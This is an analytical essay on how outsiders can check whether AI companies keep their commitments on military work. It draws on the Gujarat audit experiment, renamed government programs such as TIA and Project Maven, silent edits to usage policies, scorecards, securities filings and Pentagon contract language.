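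The regulator must recertify each audit team every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate. Despite these rules, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples, since plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them. The industry went to court to have the requirement abolished because the regulator wasn't following up, but lost.

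In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

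The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of these plants too, without telling the auditors this might happen. The table compares the two groups at that point. The last two rows are approximate figures from the study's regression estimates. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Particulate matter is soot and dust from the boiler chimney.

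| | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, when re-checked | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, when re-checked | 56% | 62% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of the re-checked readings were over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would make a plant appear compliant without attracting attention. All of these auditors held valid certificates.

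These figures show how much a clean report lowered the chance of a violation, assuming that auditors never recorded a compliant reading as over the limit. Where plants hired their auditors, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit and auditors passed about 65% of those, so a clean report lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%. Where the researchers assigned the auditors, about 38% of readings were over the limit and auditors passed about 14% of those, so a clean report lowered the chance from 38% to 8%.

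In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so bad auditors don't explain the difference. Even at the assigned plants, reporting wasn't fully honest, as the 39% and 14% in the table show.

The plants responded to the better audits by polluting less. Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest. This matches how the regulator punished plants, which gave the dirtiest ones the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure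 or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every plant under the new rules got it at the same time. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the results might fade after two years, for example if the engineers who did the re-checks began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at around $7,300.

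Missing reports were another problem. Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that, among plants that hired their own auditors, the dirtiest were especially likely not to file. If so, the submitted reports would have made the plants look cleaner overall than they were, even if every auditor had been honest. Similarly, an AI company that publishes reviews of only some of its defense contracts may be leaving out the ones that would look worst.

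Gujarat is one state and most of the plants were textile factories, so the numbers won't apply elsewhere, but the conflict of interest is much more widespread. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the company under audit hires the auditor directly. They also cite a comparison of credit ratings for the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

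### What carries over to classified AI work

All these researchers could measure what companies actually did. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and classified AI is one of them. Outsiders can't count how often an analyst asked a model to search Americans' data, or re-check a sample of the answers. So nobody can say what share of AI companies keep their military commitments, and the 54% figure for unused pay plans can't be used to estimate it. Chief executives had a personal reason to leave those plans unused, since the plans put their own pay at risk. An AI company would have different reasons for breaking or keeping a red line.

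The Pentagon's position as a customer also differs from that of the Gujarat regulator, which wanted accurate readings and could punish polluters. The red lines restrict the Pentagon's own conduct, and it has military reasons to hide its use of AI even if it is following every rule. The government also decides who gets a security clearance, so King and Lenox's informed outsiders are hard to find. People with clearances depend on the government for access, and people without them can't see how the AI is used.

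The Gujarat results are most useful for judging reviews that AI companies commission or carry out themselves. Outsiders can ask who chose the reviewer, who pays, whether anyone repeats the checks and what happens to a reviewer who gets it wrong. OpenAI's assurance that it can verify compliance with its own red lines does poorly on the first three questions, and a review that Anthropic, Google or Microsoft paid for would have the same weaknesses. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because a plant that hires an auditor may be hiding its own pollution, whereas an AI company would be checking a customer and may sincerely want to catch misuse. It would still risk losing the customer by reporting it.

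Audits can also work when the detailed findings stay secret. The re-checks in Gujarat worked even though nobody published the readings, and after the first year even the regulator received only summary figures, with too little detail to punish a particular plant. If the Pentagon gave them access, inspectors with security clearances could re-check a random sample of an AI company's reviews in the same way and publish only how often they disagreed with the company.

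## Government programs that continued under new names

People outside a classified program can't re-check its results, but they can often see when its name, budget line or main contractor changes. When a program disappears from public documents, though, they may be unable to tell for years whether it ended or an agency moved it somewhere less visible. Reporters and auditors eventually found out for several American programs.

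### Total Information Awareness

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, and his friend Brian Sharkey proposed a system to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and Americans' personal records. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took up the idea in 2002 as Total Information Awareness (TIA) and put Poindexter in charge. TIA wasn't classified. Poindexter gave speeches about it, and DARPA invited contractors to conferences on it. Many people were outraged, partly because of Poindexter's role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. In May 2003 DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, but the change satisfied few people. Poindexter resigned in August, and Congress cut off the funding later that year.

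Shane Harris reported in National Journal (2006) that two of TIA's main parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, an office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The consulting firm Hicks & Associates was building the first, a prototype that tied TIA's tools together, under a $19 million contract. Sharkey, a Hicks executive, emailed subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball". The second, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed from Genoa II to Topsail.

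Harris had obtained internal documents, but public ones also supported the match because officials had reused their old descriptions. A Pentagon document on agreements from fiscal year 2004 called Basketball a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would give early warning and support decisions, the same wording used in the 2002 contract papers for the TIA prototype. In October 2005, a government press release announced a $3.7 million Topsail award to SAIC, the defense contractor that owned Hicks, in language almost identical to earlier descriptions of Genoa II. Although anyone could have searched for those phrases, the new names seem to have reached the press only in February 2006, more than two years after Congress acted. SourceWatch quotes a Newsweek story, published two weeks before Harris's, which reported that TIA's core survived as Topsail, without the futures market in the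 original plan.

The move may well have been legal. As Harris explained in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, Congress eliminated most of TIA at DARPA but left a loophole that let some projects continue on money from the intelligence agencies' classified budget. Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close TIA, still had to ask in a 2006 hearing whether its projects had continued elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session. Harris took that as a yes and was probably right, but a careful official might give the same reply to any question about classified work.

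National Journal could not establish whether Basketball lasted beyond September 2004, and by early 2006 the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts was canceling the program for lack of funds. The documents also don't show that the NSA used TIA's tools to eavesdrop on Americans. The greater concern for anyone who relies on safeguards is that the new sponsor may have dropped or scaled back the original prototype's privacy technology, which had reassured the public.

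### A wiretap tool and a passenger screening plan

The FBI's Carnivore was closer to a simple renaming. Agents with a court order attached this software to an internet provider's network to pick out a suspect's traffic. It became controversial in 2000, and by early 2001 the FBI had renamed it DCS1000. The agency, purpose and legal authority stayed the same, and the press reported the new name almost immediately. The FBI then stopped using the software. In 2005 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, published reports that the FBI had sent to Congress, which showed that the bureau had used commercial products for its internet wiretaps in fiscal years 2002 and 2003. An outsider tracking either name would have thought the wiretaps had stopped.

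The government announced both the end of one airline passenger screening program and the start of its replacement. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began work in March 2003 on CAPPS II, a system to identify higher-risk travelers for extra checks. Critics objected most to its use of personal data bought from companies. The Department of Homeland Security canceled CAPPS II in August 2004, partly over privacy, after a critical review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. TSA launched Secure Flight that same month. USINFO (2004), a government news service, reported that TSA would take over from the airlines the job of checking names against expanded terrorist watch lists, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended.

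Some of CAPPS II carried over into Secure Flight. GAO's *Aviation Security* (March 2005) reported that TSA had run initial tests on the CAPPS II system that would support the testing of Secure Flight. Later that year, GAO reported that TSA had also used personal information from commercial sources in its tests, and that TSA's fall 2004 privacy notices had not made the public fully aware of this. The use of commercial data had done much to end CAPPS II. The American Civil Liberties Union did see real differences between the two programs, and listed them element by element in *Secure Flight compared to CAPPS II* (2005).

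The public learned of the carry-over within about a year, much sooner than with TIA. Congress had ordered GAO to report on ten aspects of Secure Flight's development, and Washington Technology's *GAO unsure of Secure Flight screening program* (2005) reported that TSA had met one of the ten requirements, by setting up an oversight board. No comparable auditor reported publicly on TIA's successors, so the public learned of them only after a reporter obtained the relevant documents.

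### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to build software that could find people and vehicles in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version because they found it useless, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Even after the software began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

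Google joined that year through ECS Federal, a firm the Pentagon had hired, so Google's name was not on the main contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published messages from September 2017 in which Aileen Black, who worked on defense sales at Google, set out the terms. Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, and Black expected the program's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and the Pentagon would "not say anything about Google without our approval".

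In the emails, Google staff also disagreed about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared that the press would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. She called the subject "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the company's message about "Humanistic AI". Black argued that the news would get out anyway, perhaps through a Freedom of Information Act request, and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms". Google announced nothing. The messages are good evidence that staff saw a conflict between the work and the company's image, but much weaker evidence that anyone at Google believed the company was building weapons.

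About six months later, in March 2018, details spread on an internal mailing list, and Conger and Cameron reported them in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google told them that it was supplying open-source software for recognizing objects in unclassified data, that the system flagged images for people to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only". The Pentagon wouldn't name its contractors. Each of Google's statements may have been accurate, but an analyst can pass a flagged image to someone who plans strikes, so "non-offensive" described only the software's immediate task. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, Google's team was also considering "more challenging use-cases" for the military. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with Black's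 $15 million, unless Greene was counting something narrower, and it left out the growth that the sales team expected.

More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost. Some engineers had already refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government work, and BNN Bloomberg (2018) described their refusal as a catalyst for the larger protest. On June 1, Greene told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 with "no follow-on," according to The Washington Times (2018). Google published its AI principles the same month.

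Google kept its promise not to renew its Maven contract, but parts of its technology stayed in the project. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved this. Walker didn't explain in the email how Google would be paid. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms also remained in use, and another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. Any employees who thought Google's technology had left the project in March 2019 were wrong by most of a year, although Google had promised only not to renew.

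Other suppliers soon took Google's place on Maven. The Next Web (2019), citing Business Insider, reported that Palantir was working on Maven under the internal name "Tron", and Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* reported that Microsoft and Amazon had also stepped in. Amazon was already involved, since Black's 2017 emails mention Maven workloads on its cloud. Palantir had begun working in 2018 on a single screen for Maven's detections, maps and other data, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System.

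The project also moved between agencies. It began under the Pentagon's intelligence undersecretary. In 2022 the Biden administration started dividing it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, and the CDAO, though *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Congress was holding up the transfer. According to a Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), Maven moved to the geospatial agency in 2023 and is a "program of record" there, meaning it has its own long-term place in the defense budget. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September and to consolidate its administration under the CDAO. Readers of budget papers can easily confuse the two, because the same label has been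 applied to different things called Maven three years apart.

Maven kept its name but now does far more. The software that put boxes around trucks is now part of a system that also ranks the available aircraft or weapons for a strike and lets the user order it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The US military used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Palantir's contract ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Google's 2018 description of Maven is therefore a poor guide to what the program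 does today.

### A test of continuity

These histories suggest comparing a program's purpose, funding, staff or contractors, and data or code with those of any apparent successor before deciding whether the program has ended.

| Program | Purpose | Money | Staff or contractors | Data or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA to Basketball and Topsail | Same | Often the same contracts, now in the classified budget | Same main contractor | Same core, perhaps without the privacy tools |
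| Carnivore to DCS1000 | Same | Still the FBI's | Still the FBI | Same, then commercial software |
| CAPPS II to Secure Flight | Narrower | Still TSA's | Still TSA | Some of each carried into testing |
| Project Maven to Maven Smart System | Much wider | Continued and grew | Google left, Palantir took the lead | Google's algorithms until early 2020 |

Whether the program's purpose survived matters most. If it didn't, shared staff and code may only mean that an agency reused what it had. A shared contractor is especially weak evidence, because the few firms cleared for secret work appear on many unrelated projects. SAIC's name on a Topsail contract would prove little by itself. It is much harder to explain why an odd phrase about a "closed-loop" prototype reappeared word for word two years later unless the work was the same. Funding that moves under an existing contract is also good evidence,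 but the classified budget hides most such moves.

Whether TIA's purpose survived depends on how broadly that purpose is defined. If it was to find terrorists in data, it could hardly end while the United States had intelligence agencies. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove comes close to this view in a post on TeachPrivacy, arguing that various agencies were pursuing TIA's goals and techniques less systematically even while TIA had the public's attention. Solove may be right about the agencies, but under a definition that broad, TIA would count as continuing whatever happened to it. A fairer approach is to define the purpose by what critics objected to and check whether that survived.

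By that standard, Secure Flight was a different program from CAPPS II. The objection to CAPPS II was that it would sort passengers by risk with the help of commercial data, while the plan for Secure Flight was for TSA to match names against watch lists. That change of purpose matters more than the fact that TSA ran both programs and reused some technology. TSA's use of commercial data in the 2004 and 2005 tests is a serious reason to doubt this conclusion, and would have reversed it if TSA had built that data into the working system. The conclusion holds only for the period before TSA began sorting passengers into risk categories under the Secure Flight name.

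In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, announced that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and a deputy, whereas earlier versions listed other officials. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that its program director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The public name change is fairly harmless, but without the fuller staff list, outsiders lack evidence they would need to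 follow the next reorganization.

### From the program to the company

A renamed program is poor evidence that a company has broken a commitment. The government chooses the names and decides what to classify, and its suppliers may have no say in either. Hicks & Associates is a partial exception, because one of its executives passed on the new code name and an employee reminded colleagues to refer to TIA as terminated. But nothing in the reporting suggests that Hicks had publicly promised to stay out of such work, so there is no known public commitment to compare its conduct against.

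Maven also shows that a program can continue after a company leaves it. It easily passes the continuity test, yet by 2020 Google's contract, engineers and algorithms were all gone from the program. It would have been a mistake to infer Google's conduct from Maven's survival, or to infer from Google's exit that the technology industry had backed away. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google was back in Pentagon AI work by 2026. Google returned under a new contract, so this was a change of policy rather than a hidden continuation of the old job. Suppliers can change without disturbing a program much. The Pentagon had moved all of its Maven work off Anthropic's models by September 2026, according to Vincent, and Maven kept growing.

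Outsiders should therefore run the four comparisons on the company's share of the work. After March 2019, Google was probably still earning money from Maven for a time, its engineers were apparently no longer helping, and its code or servers were still in use. Nearly all of this information came from a leaked email and a book published seven years later, because the Pentagon has exempted Maven from reporters' records requests since soon after the Google controversy.

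A company's promise not to work on a particular program may not cover that program's successor. Replicator, a Pentagon effort to produce thousands of cheap drones, has moved to a unit called the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that this group co-sponsored a contest for software to direct drone swarms, and that one successful entry, led by Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. A search for "OpenAI" and "Replicator" could easily miss this work. Whether the work is compatible with OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons depends on what the model does after it has translated the order.

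## What companies publish about their own conduct

Outsiders can read most of a company's promises without a leak or a records request, but the promises are usually on web pages that the company can edit. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four large American developers loosened their public rules on military work.

| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 10, 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
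| Anthropic, June 2024 | One set of bans for every customer | The same bans, but Anthropic may agree on different limits with some government customers |
| Meta, by November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | Military use allowed |
| Google, February 4, 2025 | A list of work it would not do, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list, but a promise to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

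### Who announced what

OpenAI deleted its ban on using ChatGPT for "military and warfare" while rewriting its whole usage policy page. The change log entry in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still records only that the new text was "clearer" and had "more service-specific guidance". The public learned of the deletion two days after the rewrite from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone could let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control.

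OpenAI defended itself by saying the old ban was unclear. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said the company was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that the word "military" might have ruled this out. This defense has some merit, because the ban came under a heading about activities with a high risk of physical harm, and defending software hardly fits there. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for cyber defense. It also seems to have started work that it thought its own rule might forbid. In 2023 it had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, so the ban was a poor guide to OpenAI's conduct even while it was in force.

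*Responsible AI*, the blog post Google published the day it changed its AI principles, introduced new principles built on "three core tenets" but didn't mention that Google had removed its list of forbidden work. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported the removal, based on screenshots of the old page. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same blog post, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). Google did add a note to its 2018 announcement directing readers to the new principles, as The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons* pointed out.

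Google's *AI Principles* used to list uses of AI that the company ruled out. The list covered weapons only where injuring people was the technology's "principal purpose or implementation", and Google said it "may evolve". Human Rights Watch (2025) couldn't tell how far Google had followed the principles, but observed that Google's workers had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project. Google has since removed the list, so workers can no longer cite it.

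Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage bans in a post on expanding government access to Claude. It said it had written contract terms that let selected agencies use its models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as early warning of military activity. It said all its other bans would stay, including the one on designing or using weapons.

Changes to the usage policy itself were harder to track. Anthropic's public archive holds two copies of its *Usage Policy* (2024), both marked as effective on June 6, 2024, but only one includes the paragraph that allows special terms for governments. Since that paragraph is also in the current policy, Anthropic presumably added it without changing the date. This was hardly concealment, because Anthropic had announced the exceptions and kept both copies, but anyone who relied on the effective date would have missed the edit.

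A more serious mismatch appeared on February 27, 2026. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an undated help page, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company may allow, and states that the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance remain for government customers. But Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published that day, said the company supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Designing an ordinary missile is lawful, so Anthropic appears to have been willing to allow work that its help page ruled out. The page may have been out of date, or it may have described only the standard terms. Either way, someone who relied on it would have thought Anthropic's limits were much stricter than the ones it was defending in public.

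Meta is the least documented of the four. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024, Fortune) reports that Meta first prohibited military use of Llama and later announced that it was allowed. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta can do little to enforce either rule.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all received Pentagon awards in July 2025, about eighteen, thirteen and five months after their respective edits. A company has little reason to publicly weaken a popular promise unless it wants to be free to do what the promise forbade, so a loosened rule is better evidence about its plans than a tightened one. It's weaker evidence about when the work began. Hays reported in November 2024, when Google's list was still up, that Pentagon agencies were testing models from all four companies. Those tests didn't necessarily break Google's rules, which never banned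 all military work.

### A red line with more words

OpenAI was more open in 2026. In July it published principles for national security work, introduced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It had consulted employees and sought independent judgment from an outside expert, David Kris. OpenAI added the principles to its usage policy in the fall and explicitly mentioned national security in the change log. The policy now bans weapons work, as well as national security uses that OpenAI hasn't reviewed and approved, but OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

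OpenAI says its July principles are consistent with the red lines it announced in February, one of which was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." In July, OpenAI ruled out systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. It added that this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action" and that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". A commander might approve a type of target, an area and a time limit, and let a drone running an OpenAI model pick its own targets within them. Read plainly, the February red line forbids this, but the July text might allow it after extra scrutiny.

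The principles also define mass domestic surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. A large program that a statute authorized and partly limited might fall outside that part of the definition, though other parts would still forbid using such a program to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

OpenAI may well be right that the two texts agree, if its contract gives "direct" a narrow meaning or is stricter than the principles. Someone who knew only the February sentence would still have expected more protection than the July text offers. OpenAI also says its decisions on particular requests will build up into something like case law, which it will share "with the company". It doesn't promise to publish those decisions, so employees may learn how the rules are applied while the public sees only the rules.

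### Catching silent edits

The simplest way to see what a company has changed in its published commitments is to compare the current page with an archived copy. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* quoted a copy archived on February 22, 2024 to show what Google had removed. Archived copies also narrow down the date of an edit, since it must have happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new. Google's list was still up a week before Bloomberg noticed the change, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Werdmuller (2025), *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. An outsider who had just the 2024 copy and the new page could have narrowed the date only to a period of almost a year.

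Business partners' websites can also hold copies of older policies. The data company Databricks hosts OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) on its documentation site. That version banned automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as national security without human review. OpenAI tightened the rule in the 2026 version, which bans automating "high-stakes actions", defined to include decisions and transactions.

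Policy trackers automate the comparison by downloading each page on a schedule, saving it and checking its text against the previous copy. One tracker, ConductAtlas, saved Anthropic's latest usage policy on October 21, 2026, three weeks before it took effect. It also recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from the contents that would change if a single letter did. Anyone with the file can use the code to check that nobody has altered it since the tracker recorded the code. The code doesn't prove that Anthropic published that text, so a second, independent copy is still useful.

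Trackers also make mistakes. In July 2026 ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's usage policies and then found that the two versions were identical. It also reported that Anthropic's latest policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", although the 2024 policy already banned producing or designing weapons. Anthropic had added detail, such as bans on software for targeting and fire control and on putting weapons on drones. ConductAtlas labels its summary of the policy as written by a model and not read by a person. It's better to use a tracker to find an edit and then read both versions of the policy.

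Companies' notices are convenient but selective. Anthropic emails business customers when it updates its usage policy, and OpenAI has a sign-up form for updates. In August 2025, Anthropic published a summary of its policy changes that didn't highlight its new weapons wording. Reporters found the wording only by comparing the old and new texts, according to *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape*. It was more specific about which weapons people must not build, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide it. If companies leave out harmless changes, or even ones that reflect well on them, an omission from a summary isn't strong evidence of bad faith.

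None of these methods reveals the terms a company negotiates privately. If Anthropic or OpenAI signed a much looser contract, a tracker would show no change.

### Scorecards

Researchers also grade companies on what they publish. The most relevant study for testing promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, protecting unreleased models from theft and labeling AI-made content.

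Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments, and answered all of them for each company. They collected documents the companies had released by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company got the point for a question only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, so it got no point if the search found no documents.

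The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Palantir.

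These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, so that companies controlled their own scores. But the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security might have good reason not to disclose it, and would then score zero, the same as a company with no security. Some of the zeros also went to companies that the promise didn't fit well, because a few of the 16 mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

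High scores have a similar problem. One question was whether a company reports "domains of inappropriate use" for its models, which a company can satisfy by publishing a list of forbidden uses, whether or not its customers obey it. OpenAI came first in a study that covered 2024, the year it removed "military and warfare" from its list. The deletion wouldn't have lowered its score as long as some list remained.

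None of the 30 questions covers defense contracts, military customers or classified work. The closest concern sharing information with governments and testing models for national security risks, meaning risks from misuse of the models rather than from a government's use of them. OpenAI's 83% is therefore not evidence that it keeps its promises about war. The omission isn't the study's fault, since the White House commitments didn't cover the subject either. The study also leaves out xAI and all Chinese developers, because none of them had signed the commitments. Before relying on any scorecard, a reader can check whether its questions include the word "military" and whether the graders accepted the company's own account as proof.

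Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it, fit the particular kind of company, and let the public verify the result, for example through a report six months later. These recommendations suit military red lines fairly well. "No mass domestic surveillance" is a goal of sorts, but no developer has said what evidence would show an outsider that it was keeping that promise on a classified network.

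### Statements that carry legal liability

False statements are riskier for a company in a securities filing than in a blog post. Companies listed on US stock exchanges, such as Microsoft, Palantir and Google's parent Alphabet, must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that matter to the value of their shares, and the commission can bring its own case. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the annual report, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. Lawyers therefore check filings closely, and companies usually word them carefully, even if that makes them less appealing. If a filing describes military work more broadly than the company's blog does, the filing is probably the better guide.

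Investors can sue a public company over statements on its blog, but US courts have often dismissed suits over general statements of ethics, such as a commitment to act responsibly, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on them. A specific statement, for example that no military customer uses a product for targeting, carries more legal risk, so it is stronger evidence.

Filings still leave out a lot. A company has to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, which may not include what would matter to a voter. Google's 2025 Pentagon award had a ceiling of $200 million, less than a tenth of 1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, so investors might not care about it even if thousands of Google's employees did. A company must generally attach its most important contracts to its filings, but it can black out terms that are commercially sensitive and not important to investors. Securities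 rules also forbid companies from putting classified information in a filing, so an annual report that doesn't mention classified work isn't evidence that the company does none.

In the risk sections of their reports, companies list everything that could go wrong, because a warning helps protect them if it does. A warning that customers might misuse a product, or that defense work might upset employees, therefore doesn't show how strict a company's controls are. Changes in wording are more informative. If a company has described a risk in the same words for five years and then adds a sentence about weapons, its lawyers probably had a reason for adding it.

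The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, including claims in blog posts and privacy policies as well as advertisements. The agency can also subpoena internal records that outsiders cannot get from archives or scorecards, and it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A company that destroys documents or lies in response to a subpoena risks prosecution.

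A subpoena is weak evidence that either company did anything wrong, because investigators issue subpoenas to find out whether someone did. Most of what the companies hand over will also stay confidential unless the commission files a complaint or publishes a settlement. Even published documents may contain little about defense work, since the commission's job is to protect consumers, not government buyers like the Pentagon. The commission could perhaps argue that people chose a chatbot because its maker had promised not to help spy on them, but that would be an unusual case. It is also part of the government that buys the models, so it has little incentive to publish evidence about how the military uses them.

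## How the wording of military AI contracts limits or permits use

A contract governs the military's use of a company's AI, and its terms can be looser or stricter than the usage policy on the company's website. Almost all of these contracts' wording is secret, but OpenAI has published four passages from its agreement for classified networks, and reporters have quoted parts of Google's.

### The "any lawful use" memo

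In a January 9 memo on the department's AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave an under secretary 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement law scholar Tillipman (2026) thinks this can reasonably be read to cover a model's built-in refusals as well as contract terms.

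According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, the Pentagon argues that it should handle national security under existing laws and regulations, without a private company dictating to it. That argument depends on the law covering the uses people worry about, but Senator Warren pointed out that the law doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons.

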